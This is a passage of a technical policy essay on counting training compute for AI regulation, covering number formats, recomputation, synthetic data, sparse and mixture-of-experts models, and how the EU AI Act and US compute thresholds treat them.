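The doubled total reflects twice as much training, since the developer could process twice as many tokens in the same time. For a given model and dataset, 6 × P × D is the same in either format, so under equal counting, switching to FP8 halves the chip time but doesn't change the FLOP count. If operations were counted in proportion to their bits, the two runs in the table would have the same total.

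Someone who knows a model's chip-hours but not its number format can easily misjudge which side of a threshold the model is on. At 50% utilisation, 4 million H100-hours come to 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^25 in FP8. The AI Act's threshold for "systemic risk", 10^25 FLOP, is between the two. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the rulebook for its database, mentions a medical model, MedBERT, whose developers reported training on one chip for a week, but not which format they used or whether they used the chip's specialised circuits. These missing details could change the estimate fourfold.

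Erben and colleagues suggest that when jobs with different number formats share a chip, the developer should use the chip's peak speed for the shortest format. This tends to overstate the total number of operations, which they consider safer than understating it.

### Recomputed activations

The backward pass needs the inputs x that each layer received in the forward pass, which are called activations. Storing all of them takes a lot of memory, so developers often delete some and recalculate them when the backward pass needs them. Recalculating all of them means running the forward pass twice, which raises the total by a third, from 6 to 8 operations per parameter and token.

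The Frontier Model Forum, an organisation of leading AI developers, leaves recomputation out of the total in its *Issue Brief*. The Forum reasons that the extra operations only save memory and don't make the model more capable. A developer with enough memory would get the same model without them. The European Commission also says developers "need not" include recomputation. Developers may therefore count it or leave it out, so two companies that trained identical models in identical ways could report totals a third apart.

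Leaving recomputation out makes sense if FLOP are meant to represent a model's capability, but less sense if they are meant to represent chip use, because a recomputed operation takes as much time and electricity as any other.

Whether the chip-based estimate includes recomputation depends on how the developer measures utilisation. If 50% is the share of the peak that the chips achieved, and the developer recomputed everything, only 37.5% of the peak went into operations that count, and the Commission's example would fall from 6.6 to 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Many developers calculate utilisation from the number of tokens they process per second, counting 6P operations per token. This measure, called model FLOP utilisation, excludes recomputation. The Commission asks for "GPU utilisation" without specifying which measure to use.

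### How far the two estimates differ

For well-documented models, the two methods can agree closely. OpenAI applied both to AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards for five to six days, and got about 5 × 10^17 FLOP either way. For a project that used AI to search for better network designs, the chip-based estimate was 1.4 times the other.

A gap of that size is typical. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates from Epoch AI's database and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so the gap was much larger for some models. They don't break the difference down by cause. Full recomputation alone could account for a factor of 1.33, and a wrong guess about utilisation could account for more.

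They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, the square root of their product. Estimates of 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP would give 1.18 × 10^25, which differs from each by the same factor. The study's annex recommends the harmonic mean instead, apparently by mistake. The two means are almost equal when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, but when they differ by a factor of ten, the geometric mean is 3.2 times the lower estimate and the harmonic mean is only 1.8 times the lower estimate.

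Averaging works well if each method is as likely to be too high as too low. It works less well if the chip-based estimate is higher because it includes recomputation, since the mean would then include some operations that the rules exclude. Averaging can also hide a threshold crossing. A developer with estimates of 0.8 and 1.12 × 10^25 would have a mean of 0.95 × 10^25 and stay below the EU threshold, even if the higher estimate was correct.

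Erben and colleagues also hope that a regulator could detect false reports by comparing the two estimates. This works only if the utilisation figure comes from an independent source. Model FLOP utilisation is 6 × P × (tokens per second) divided by the combined peak of the chips, so multiplying it by that combined peak and the training time gives 6 × P × D again. A company that understated its number of tokens would therefore get two matching estimates, both too low. Cloud provider records or electricity data, which Erben and colleagues also suggest, would be harder to fake. They treat a gap of more than ten times as a sign of false reporting, which is a very generous limit given that they report the methods usually agree to within a factor of two.

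The European Commission didn't adopt the double reporting. Developers may use any method as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report, and they must document their assumptions. A developer that reports 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP could have used 10^25 and still be within the margin. Using the 16-bit peak for a run in FP8 would be an error of 100%, well outside the margin. The reported figure has to be the developer's best judgement, so developers can't use the margin to round down. The Commission allows it mainly because developers often have to estimate the total before training is finished.

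Researchers also disagree about which method is better. The Frontier Model Forum and Epoch AI usually prefer to count from the model, because the result is more precise. Heim and Koessler recommended the same in 2024. A year later, Heim and three other researchers wrote the Joint Research Centre study, which mainly recommends counting from the chips, partly because this lets developers keep their models' design secret.

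### Where equal counting comes from

Equal counting goes back at least to 2018, when OpenAI explained in a footnote that it counted any addition or multiplication as one operation "regardless of numerical precision", which made "FLOP" a slight misnomer. OpenAI wanted to show how fast the largest training runs were growing. It found a 300,000-fold increase since 2012 and aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, so counting some operations as one-half would have made no visible difference.

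Epoch AI based its methods largely on that analysis, and its database rules apply no multiplier for different number formats. This convention is adequate for studying the history of technology, because the models in the database span many orders of magnitude. But regulators later adopted the same unit for thresholds, where a factor of two can decide whether a company has legal duties.

The Frontier Model Forum gave a reason for counting operations equally across number formats that OpenAI had not needed: "The primary driver of capabilities is the total number of operations". The Forum offers no data to support this claim, and it acknowledges that the work a chip does may differ between formats. But its recommendation doesn't obviously serve its members, since companies that train in FP8 would report half as much if each FP8 operation counted as half of a 16-bit one.

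Erben and colleagues write more specifically that if two models train with the same number of operations, one in FP32 is only marginally better than one in FP16. They cite no experiment for this, and they extend the rule of equal counting to FP8 without a separate comparison. The European Commission's guidelines, which drew on advice from the same group of experts, state that developers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", but give no reason.

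Erben and colleagues depart from their own rule when they discuss BitNet, a type of model whose parameters take only one bit each. Multiplying by such a parameter either keeps a number or reverses its sign, so the computer can replace multiplications with additions. The researchers estimate that this could reduce the formula from 6 × P × D to as little as 0.16 × P × D. They base the estimate on energy use, which is 7.66 picojoules for a 16-bit multiplication and addition and 0.20 for the BitNet equivalent, a 38-fold difference.

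But that weights operations by energy instead of counting them equally. Even if every multiplication disappeared, the additions would remain, and the factor would fall from 6 to 3. A run of 10^25 FLOP by the usual formula would be 5 × 10^24 by this count and about 2.6 × 10^23 by the energy-based one. So a rule that every operation counts as one still needs a definition of an operation, and for very short formats that definition can matter more than the choice between equal and bit-weighted counting.

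### Work outside the main training run

Which operations are counted can matter even more. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 FLOP to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total. Erben and colleagues would also count the FLOP used to choose moves, because the program's current state determined its moves and those moves would have been much less useful for training another model.

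They would usually exclude the operations used to generate text that one model writes to train another, because other developers could reuse the text. The European Commission counts those operations unless the text is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the operations for all 100. The Commission's position is closer to the AI Act, whose introduction lists synthetic data generation as part of the training total.

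This exception for public data can greatly lower a model's total. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer uses them to train a model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the text requires only forward passes, so it takes 2 × 400 billion × 1 trillion = 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training the smaller model takes 6 × 20 billion × 1 trillion = 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The smaller model's total is therefore 9.2 × 10^23 FLOP if the text stays private, but 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP if it is public. The Commission makes this exception because it may be impossible to tell public synthetic text from other public text.

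| | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number formats | Count equally | Count equally | Count equally |
| Failed experiments | Leave out | Leave out | May leave out |
| Private synthetic data | No rule | Leave out if reusable | Include, even rejected samples |
| Tolerance | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% | No detailed tracking of work below 20% of the total | Error of up to 30% |

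Views on whether to count fine-tuning, the further training after the main run, have changed quickly. In 2024 Heim and Koessler wanted to exclude it because it usually took about 1% as many operations as the main run, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Developers also repeat it many times for the same model. Erben and colleagues include it, and report that by 2025 DeepSeek had spent about 20% of R1's training compute on this later stage.

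### Integers and the legal definitions

The AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. Article 3(67) defines such an operation as any mathematical operation or assignment that involves floating-point numbers. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, uses the same threshold and the same two kinds of operation. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, referred more broadly to computational operations and gave integer and floating-point operations as examples.

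None of these definitions weights operations by number format, so every operation a definition covers counts as one. The definitions differ on integer operations, which the American texts count and the European text, read literally, excludes.

Suppose a developer trained a model in INT8, a whole-number format. To calculate one output of a layer with 8,192 inputs, the chip would perform 8,192 integer multiplications and about as many additions. It would then multiply the result by a floating-point scale factor to restore its size. About one operation in 16,000 would involve a floating-point number. Other steps in training would probably still use floating-point arithmetic, but they make up a small part of the total. If the developer could do all the large multiplications this way, a run of 10^26 operations could fall well below the European threshold.

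A court might not accept that reading. The Act describes floating-point numbers as integers scaled by an exponent of a fixed base. In INT8 training, groups of integers share a scale factor, and if that factor is a power of two, each integer with its factor fits the description. The threshold's purpose also counts against the developer, since the threshold is meant to identify models with advanced capabilities, and a model isn't less capable just because its arithmetic used integers.

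The Commission's guidelines are unclear about whether integer operations count. They require developers to count "all operations" equally, which seems to include integer operations, but the same sentence refers only to floating-point precision. According to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the guidelines are not legally binding, although they guide the Commission's enforcement. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The question has mattered financially since 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

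A developer who won the argument about integers might still gain little. Crossing 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. However, the Commission would have to make that case for each model, whereas a developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission without being asked.

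## Training experiments on number formats

Equal counting is a good measure of capability only if an operation contributes as much to training in a short number format as in a long one. Researchers can test this by training the same model in 16-bit numbers and in a shorter format, then comparing the losses. If 10^22 operations in 8 bits produce the same loss as 8 × 10^21 operations in 16 bits, each 8-bit operation contributes 0.8 times as much as a 16-bit one. Bit-weighted counting gives 8-bit operations a weight of 0.5 and 4-bit operations 0.25.

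Short formats harm training because the computer has to round. The usual 4-bit floating-point format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so 2.4 becomes 2 and 5.1 becomes 6. Developers reduce the error by dividing the numbers into blocks and storing a scale factor for each block in a more precise format.

### The effective parameter count

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, made the first systematic attempt to express the damage as a law. They trained 465 language models in formats from 3 to 16 bits. Most had 30 to 220 million parameters, and the largest test models had 1.7 billion. Rounding raised the loss in much the same way as removing parameters:

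L = A × P_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E, with P_eff = P × (1 − e^(−b/γ))

L is the loss, P the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and b the number of bits. The first term shrinks as the model grows and the second as the data grow, while E is the loss that remains however large both become. γ describes how sensitive the model is to rounding. The researchers fitted all the constants to their training runs.

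That formula covers rounding of the parameters alone. To save chip time, a developer also has to round the activations and the stored results that attention uses to look back at earlier tokens. Each of the three has its own factor, and the effective share of the model is their product. The appendix gives γ as 2.67 for parameters, 2.21 for activations and 0.96 for attention. It also adds an offset to each exponent (0.30, 1.41 and 2.42), which the main text omits for simplicity. With these constants, the effective shares are:

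| Bits | Parameters | Activations | Attention | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 100% | 99% |
| 8 | 93% | 89% | 99.7% | 83% |
| 4 | 70% | 33% | 83% | 19% |

Most of the degradation at 4 bits comes from the activations. Without the offsets, the last figure would be 64%. That would not fit the researchers' warning that training below 4 bits requires models more than four times as large.

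The shares can be converted into values per operation. An 8-bit run with a billion parameters ends with about the same loss as a 16-bit run with 830 million parameters and the same data. Since training takes 6 × P × D operations, the 16-bit run needs 83% as many as the 8-bit run, so an 8-bit operation is worth about 0.83 of a 16-bit one. By the same reasoning, a 4-bit operation is worth 0.19.

These values apply when a developer can change the size of the model. If the size is fixed, the 16-bit developer can save operations only by using less data, and the value depends on how much data the 8-bit run uses. With the fitted constants, a billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens in 8 bits matches the same model trained on about 16.5 billion in 16 bits, so the value is again about 0.82. With a trillion tokens, the 8-bit run matches a 16-bit run on only about 340 billion, and the value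 falls to 0.34. Further tokens lower the loss very little after so much data, so it takes many of them to make up for the rounding. Kumar and colleagues warn that their constants depend on the model design and dataset, so these figures show the direction of the effect better than its size.

### The cheapest number of bits

A shorter format can be worth using even if each operation achieves less, because the chip performs more operations in the same time. Kumar and colleagues assume that compute is proportional to the number of bits, b, which changes 6 × P × D to (6/16) × P × D × b. Under this assumption, the best format is the one with the largest effective share per bit. The table shows the effective share per bit relative to 16 bits, which is set to 1.

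| Bits | 16 | 12 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective training per unit of cost | 1.00 | 1.30 | 1.67 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 0.77 |

The optimum is therefore 7 to 8 bits. It doesn't depend on the budget, since a larger budget raises every entry by the same factor. The researchers also trained models of up to 1.6 billion parameters on equal budgets in floating-point formats from FP4 to FP32. The best results again came at around 7 to 8 bits. At 4 bits, however, floating-point numbers did noticeably better than the law predicted, which the researchers had fitted to integers.

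The cost model overstates the savings in the runs behind the law. Kumar and colleagues rounded only the forward pass, which accounts for two of the six operations per parameter and token. If a chip used 8 bits for those two operations and 16 for the other four, the modeled cost of an 8-bit run would be (2 × 8 + 4 × 16) ÷ (6 × 16) = 83% of that of a 16-bit run. This equals the run's effective share, so the developer would gain nothing. The gain of 67% also requires an 8-bit backward pass, and the experiments didn't measure its effect on the loss.

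They also simulated the short formats on ordinary chips, used one model design throughout and measured only loss. They point out that changing the design can close much of the gap.

### Floating-point formats and the amount of data

Two floating-point formats with the same number of bits can round numbers very differently if they split those bits differently between the exponent (the range) and the mantissa (the significant figures). A team from Tencent and three universities trained 366 models for *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) and found that the law of Kumar and colleagues fits low-bit formats poorly. Its predictions were least accurate for a 3-bit format with one exponent bit and one mantissa bit.

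The team's own law keeps the ordinary loss for 16-bit training and adds a penalty for rounding:

penalty = (D^β ÷ P^α) × log₂(block size) ÷ [γ × (exponent bits + 0.5)^δ × (mantissa bits + 0.5)^ν]

More exponent or mantissa bits reduce the penalty, and exponent bits help slightly more. Smaller blocks also help, because each scale factor fits its numbers better. The penalty grows with the number of tokens, whereas in the law of Kumar and colleagues it stays the same. Beyond some amount of data, the penalty outweighs the benefit of further training. For a model with a billion parameters, the team estimates that this happens at 1,730 trillion tokens in BF16, 27 trillion in FP8 and 0.4 trillion in FP4. If that is right, FP4 training beyond 0.4 trillion tokens makes such a model worse, although equal counting still includes each of those operations as one FLOP.

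The FP4 figure is hard to reconcile with later training runs. Even if the limit rose in proportion to model size, a model with 12 billion parameters would reach it at about 5 trillion tokens. Nvidia has trained a model of that size in a 4-bit format on 10 trillion tokens, and its loss stayed close to that of an FP8 run throughout. Smaller blocks and better rounding methods may explain the difference.

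The team estimates that the precision that makes the best use of compute lies between 4 and 8 bits for compute budgets from 10^21 to 10^31 operations, and rises with the budget. This estimate also relies on a model of compute use that the team's runs didn't follow. Most of the runs rounded only one of the two inputs to each matrix multiplication, but today's chips work faster only when both inputs are in the same format.

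### Better rounding and the backward pass

In *QuEST*, Panferov, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported much better results at 4 bits. Their method first mixes the numbers to spread a few extreme values over many others, so the format no longer has to cover such a wide range. It then chooses the scale that minimises the average rounding error. In the backward pass, it ignores corrections to numbers that rounding changed too much.

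They trained models with 30 to 800 million parameters and found that 4-bit parameters and activations gave the best accuracy for a given model size, whereas earlier work had found about 8 bits to be best. A 4-bit model could outperform a 16-bit model almost four times its size. If "size" means size in memory, the two models had nearly the same number of parameters, because a 4-bit parameter takes a quarter of the memory of a 16-bit one. The effective share at 4 bits would then be close to 1 instead of 0.19.

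Panferov and colleagues were looking for the best model to run, though, and assumed that training compute was not the limit. They kept the backward pass in 16 bits. With bit-weighted counting, such a run would count as 75% of a 16-bit run, compared with 25% for a run entirely in 4 bits. Their results show that a model can work well with 4-bit numbers, but a regulator can't use them to determine what a 4-bit operation in the backward pass is worth.

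Theory suggests that the backward pass can matter more. Wang and Mahoney (2026), in *Where, When, and How Many Bits?*, studied stochastic rounding, in which the computer chooses at random between the two nearest values. With the 4-bit format above, 2.4 becomes 2 with a probability of 60% and 3 with a probability of 40%, so the result is correct on average. They proved how the prediction error falls with compute in a very simple model, a two-layer linear network whose first layer is random and never changes. For one of their examples, the error falls as follows when the final model is an average of the parameters over the whole of training:

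| Where the computer rounds | Error proportional to |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, or only in the forward pass | C^(−1/6) |
| Only in the backward pass | C^(−1/7) |
| In both passes | C^(−1/8) |

An exact run needs only about C^(3/4) operations, apart from a constant factor, to match a run of C operations that rounds in both the forward and backward passes. Making the rounded run 10,000 times larger is thus equivalent to making the exact one 1,000 times larger, and the value of a rounded operation falls to a tenth. No fixed weight for rounded operations could be right for both small and large runs. A developer can avoid nearly all of this decline in value by adding bits as the model grows, in proportion to the logarithm of its width.

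The result is weak evidence about language models, which are far more complicated. Even in Wang and Mahoney's simulations, which didn't meet all the conditions of the proof, the error fell faster than C^(−1/8). One-bit rounding reduced the error by 9.7% compared with exact arithmetic on the same bit-weighted budget, because the savings allowed a wider model and longer training. Wang and Mahoney also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 200 million tokens. Its loss was higher when they rounded several parts of the computation than when they rounded only the activations.

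### Large runs in 4 bits

Developers have since trained much larger models in NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the 12-billion-parameter model mentioned above. The model's loss was slightly higher than that of the FP8 run after 10 trillion tokens, and its scores on most tasks were largely unaffected. This comparison doesn't measure any decline in quality from using FP8 instead of 16 bits.

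*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) compares NVFP4 with BF16. The loss with NVFP4 was less than 1% higher for a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters, and less than 0.6% higher for one with 8 billion. The larger model's test scores were comparable in the two formats. Nvidia also reports stable NVFP4 training on up to 25 trillion tokens. Wang and Mahoney found worsening with scale in their simple model, but here the gap was smaller for the larger model, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

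Nvidia sells the chips that run NVFP4, so it benefits if developers adopt the format, but other comparisons show similar gaps in loss. In *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026), a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens reached a loss of 2.169 in BF16. The loss was 0.94% higher with NVFP4, and a correction for extreme values reduced the gap to 0.59%.

*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compares several methods on an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens. The best one closes part of the gap to BF16. The ranking of the methods changes during training and settles only after many tokens, so early results are a poor guide. Short runs are enough to identify a method that fails completely, but not to predict how much accuracy a long run will lose. This is a reason to trust the large runs over the laws fitted to small ones.

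None of these runs used 4 bits for everything. Nvidia kept the most sensitive layers of Nemotron 3 in higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* reports one set of tests in which the differences between some methods disappeared when the last 15% of the network stayed in BF16.

It also matters when a run uses the short formats. In Nvidia's 12-billion-parameter experiments, switching to BF16 near the end of training closed much of the gap, so most of the training could stay in NVFP4. Wang and Mahoney likewise found that bits are more useful late in training if the developer keeps the final version of the model, as is usual, instead of an average of versions. The Tencent team's law also implies that it is better to start with few bits and add more as the data accumulate. A 4-bit operation early in a run may therefore be worth more than the same operation at the end.

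### Equal counting compared with the results

Converting a gap in loss into the value of an operation requires knowing how much extra training would close the gap. Training can reduce only the part of the loss above E. If this part is a fifth of the total, a 0.6% gap in the total loss is a 3% gap in the reducible part. In the law of Kumar and colleagues, the reducible part falls roughly as C^(−0.25) when the developer increases model size and data together, so a 3% gap corresponds to 11% fewer operations. If it falls more slowly, as C^(−0.15), the same gap corresponds to 18% fewer. For a 1% gap in the total loss, the figures are 18% and 28%.

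On these assumptions, an operation in the large NVFP4 runs was worth on average about 0.7 to 0.9 of a 16-bit one. The 4-bit operations alone were worth slightly less, because part of each run was in higher precision. If 15% of the operations were in 16 bits and the average value was 0.8, each 4-bit operation was worth 0.76. An FP8 operation should be worth at least as much as an NVFP4 one, since it rounds less.

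| Value of one operation, with 16 bits as 1 | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 1 | 1 |
| Bit-weighted counting | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Law of Kumar and colleagues (2024) | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Estimate from the large NVFP4 runs | at least 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

For both formats, equal counting is the better measure of what training achieves. It overstates a 4-bit operation by roughly 10 to 40%, whereas bit-weighted counting understates it by a factor of about three. The results support the Frontier Model Forum's claim that capability depends mainly on the number of operations. They also support Erben and colleagues' statement that FP32 is only marginally better than FP16 for the same number of operations. Under Kumar and colleagues' law, going from 16 to 32 bits increases the effective parameter count by less than 1%.

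In 2024, a regulator using the best available scaling law would have given a 4-bit training operation a weight of 0.19, close to the 0.25 that weighting by bits would give. About a year later, better methods had made the same operation worth around four times as much. A weight of 1 is safer in this respect, because improvements in rounding bring the true value closer to 1.

The estimated value of a 4-bit operation may depend on whether it is measured by loss or by test scores. If test scores really are unaffected, a 4-bit operation is worth nearly as much as a 16-bit one. However, test scores vary more by chance than loss does, so a small difference in them can go undetected.

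Developers often train a model in 16 bits and then round its parameters to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Kumar and colleagues found that this rounding does more damage the more data the model was trained on, and that beyond some point extra training makes the rounded model worse. They expect the effect not to matter at 8 bits but to be noticeable at around 5 bits for models trained on far more than 1,000 tokens per parameter. For such a model, more training operations can mean lower capability in use.

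### The energy weighting for BitNet

For BitNet, which has one-bit parameters, Erben and colleagues reached their factor of 0.16 by dividing 6 by an energy ratio of 38. Most of the saving comes from multiplications, whose energy falls from 5.21 to 0.06 picojoules. The chip still performs the additions, but their energy falls from 2.45 to 0.14 picojoules.

That ratio comes from inference, the use of a model after training, and Erben and colleagues describe the result in a footnote as an inference formula. Training includes work that one-bit parameters don't simplify. Of the six operations per parameter and token, four involve the parameter itself. The other two determine how to change the parameter, and they use only the layer's input and the error at its output, which can both still have 16 bits.

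Even with energy as the weight, the factor for training therefore can't fall below about 2 + 4/38 = 2.1 unless the developer also shortens these other numbers. Kumar and colleagues note that developers of such models usually keep the whole backward pass in higher precision, which would make the factor about 4.05.

| Factor in place of 6 | One-bit parameters in both passes | Only in the forward pass |
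|---|---|---|
| Weighted by energy | 2.1 | 4.05 |
| Every operation counts as one | 4 | 5 |

The lower row applies if the chip skips every multiplication by a one-bit parameter but still performs the additions. In all four cases, the factor is at least 13 times the proposed 0.16.

The energy weighting departs from equal counting and also conflicts with the advice of Erben and colleagues, in the same passage, to count the operations that the chip actually performs. If energy were the right weight, an FP8 operation would also have to count less than an FP16 one. The weights would also change with the hardware, since the ratio of 38 applies to one chip manufacturing process. The study cites savings for BitNet of about 9-fold to 39-fold.

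### How quickly new formats spread

Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* (2025) traces which formats developers have used in training since 2008. FP16 and BF16 each took about three years to reach half of new models and became the default within five. If FP8 follows the same pattern, it would be standard by around 2028, and 4-bit training might follow. Epoch AI published this forecast in May 2025, when it was still unclear whether 4-bit training was stable. Nvidia reported its 10-trillion-token NVFP4 run about four months later.

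Epoch AI could identify the number format for only 272 of 837 notable models. It used a language model to search technical reports and published code, and found 8 errors when it checked 194 of the results by hand. Missing information is a bigger problem than these errors, because developers have disclosed less about many of the best-known recent models. Early adopters of new formats have often been among the top 10% of models by training compute, so the models nearest to a legal threshold are especially likely to use a new format. Outsiders who estimate the training compute of these models from chip-hours may not know which format the developer used.

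## Which operations count in sparse models

Counting every operation equally leaves open whether to include arithmetic that a chip skips, or multiplications by zero, which add nothing to the result. Sparse models have many of one or the other. For one well-known model, the choice of rule changes the total 18-fold, far more than any choice between number formats would.

### Experts that sit idle

In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the layers are divided into experts. When a token reaches such a layer, a small component called the router calculates a score for each expert. The model runs the token through the few highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to those with higher scores. It does no arithmetic with the other experts' parameters for this token, in either the forward or the backward pass. The next token may go to different experts.

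*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) lists the parameters of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024. Most of its layers have 257 experts of 44 million parameters each, or 11.3 billion per layer. Each token goes through one fixed expert and eight that the router picks, so it uses 396 million of these parameters, or 3.5%. The router has only 1.8 million. Including attention and the other parts that every token passes through, 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for each token.

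DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025). The formula 6 × P × D then gives two very different totals:

- Active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Total parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion = 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The first is a third of the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and the second is six times the threshold.

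The chip time suggests that the active-parameter total is closer to the arithmetic performed. According to the survey, training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market that matches its peak speeds in 8-bit and 16-bit formats. Running continuously at their FP8 peak, these chips could have performed about 2.0 × 10^25 operations, a third of the total-parameter figure. The active-parameter figure implies that they ran at 17% of their FP8 peak, or 33% of their 16-bit peak, which is plausible for a run that mixed the two formats.

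Counting active parameters is harder when a developer assembles the experts from finished models. Erben and colleagues consider ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP and then combined into one mixture-of-experts model. They would count only the largest of the ten, not the total of 10^26, because combining models mostly reuses abilities that the models already have. They admit that a developer could hide operations this way, but see no evidence yet that anyone would gain from it. The gain would be clearer under a cap, since a developer could train ten models just below the limit and combine them into one that it would not be allowed to train in a single run.

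### Two zeros in every four parameters

Fine-grained sparsity sets individual parameters to zero. In the 2:4 pattern, which Nvidia's recent chips support, at least two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero. The chip stores the other two along with their positions. Suppose the four parameters are 0, 3, 0 and −2, and their inputs are 5, 1, 4 and 2. The full calculation is

0 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 0 × 4 + (−2) × 2 = −1

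The chip uses the stored positions to pick out the second and fourth inputs, then calculates only 3 × 1 + (−2) × 2 = −1. This gives the same answer with half the operations.

Training saves less than half of the operations, because two of the six per parameter and token don't involve the parameter itself. If the chip skips the zeros in the other four, it performs four operations instead of six. It may be able to skip them only in the forward pass, because the backward pass reads the parameters by column instead of by row, and the zeros may no longer fall two to a group. In that case, the chip performs five operations.

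### The doubled peak on the data sheet

Nvidia's data sheet for the H100 lists a 16-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, marked "with sparsity". The peak for dense models is half that, the 989 trillion used earlier. In sparse mode, the chip still performs about 989 trillion operations per second, and Nvidia's figure also counts the ones it skips.

Using the larger figure, 1,979 trillion, for a dense run doubles the estimate. The European Commission's example of 370,000 H100-hours would rise from 6.6 × 10^23 to 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, above the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The mistake is easy to make because 1,979 trillion is also the H100's dense peak in FP8, so readers can't tell from the number alone which peak it is. Using the FP8 peak with sparsity, 3,958 trillion, for a dense 16-bit run would overstate the estimate by a factor of four.

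Calculating the utilisation from the same peak removes the error. A chip that achieves 400 trillion FLOP per second runs at 40% of the dense peak or 20% of the sparse one, and multiplying either percentage by its own peak gives 400 trillion again. The error occurs when an outsider multiplies the sparse peak from a data sheet by a utilisation typical of dense runs.

For runs that do use 2:4 sparsity, Erben and colleagues tell developers in the main text to substitute the matching peak and in the annex to adjust the utilisation. If the matching peak is the doubled one, the total includes the skipped operations, which they say to leave out. To count only the operations performed, a developer should use the dense peak.

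### Whether to count multiplications by zero

Erben and colleagues would count only operations that involve active parameters in a mixture-of-experts model and non-zero parameters in a model with fine-grained sparsity. They reason that both kinds of sparsity reduce training compute while preserving the model's capabilities, and they want the total to reflect the operations performed.

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) would count multiplications and additions of zero. They point out that the hardware performs these operations even when the final model didn't need them in theory, and that developers often use zeros on purpose to improve performance. One of their examples is dropout, which sets a random selection of values to zero at each training step so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. They also worry that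 developers will exploit any narrow definition, so they object to leaving out recomputed activations, as the Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission allow.

The two rules mostly agree on mixture-of-experts models, because the hardware performs no operations for an idle expert. They can differ when the software reserves a fixed number of places for tokens in each expert. A common setting reserves twice as many places as an even spread of tokens would need, so at least half stay empty. If the chip processes the empty places as rows of zeros, the experts' arithmetic doubles. Casper and colleagues would count the added operations, but Erben and colleagues would not.

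The non-zero rule fails when the chip can't skip the zeros. If a developer sets half the parameters to zero in scattered positions instead of the 2:4 pattern, an ordinary chip still performs every multiplication and takes just as long, but the developer reports half the total. The experiments below show that the model is only slightly worse, so a developer could use this method to stay below a cap without reducing the computation.

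Counting only the operations the hardware performs has the opposite weakness, because the total depends on the equipment. Two developers could train the same 2:4 model on the same data and get identical parameters, but the one whose chips skip zeros would report four or five operations per parameter per token, while the other would report six. That difference makes sense if FLOP are meant to measure chip use, but the two models pose the same risk. A developer near the limit could also lower its count by up to a third by buying newer chips.

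### What a partly empty model is worth

Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, measured how much setting parameters to zero reduces what a model learns. They trained Llama-type language models with different shares of zeros, setting the smallest parameters to zero before each forward pass. They then fitted an effective parameter count, as Kumar and colleagues did for number formats. A model with 50% zeros performed like a dense model with 87.1% as many parameters, and one with 75% zeros like a dense model with 62.2% as many.

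The zeros in these models could fall anywhere within a row. The 2:4 pattern is stricter and raises the loss more. In a test with a 100-million-parameter model and 10 billion tokens, the loss was 3.274 with 2:4 and 3.223 with looser patterns that also had 50% zeros. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, a widely used formula from 2022, that gap is equivalent to losing about another 17% of the parameters. This would lower the effective share for 2:4 from 0.87 to roughly 0.72, though the law's constants come from different data.

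Dividing the effective share by the share of operations that a rule counts gives the value of one counted operation, with a dense operation as 1:

| Pattern | Effective share | Value if only non-zero parameters count | Value if performed operations count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% zeros, scattered | 0.87 | 1.74 | 0.87 |
| 75% zeros, scattered | 0.62 | 2.49 | 0.62 |
| 2:4 | about 0.72 | about 1.4 | about 0.9 to 1.1 |

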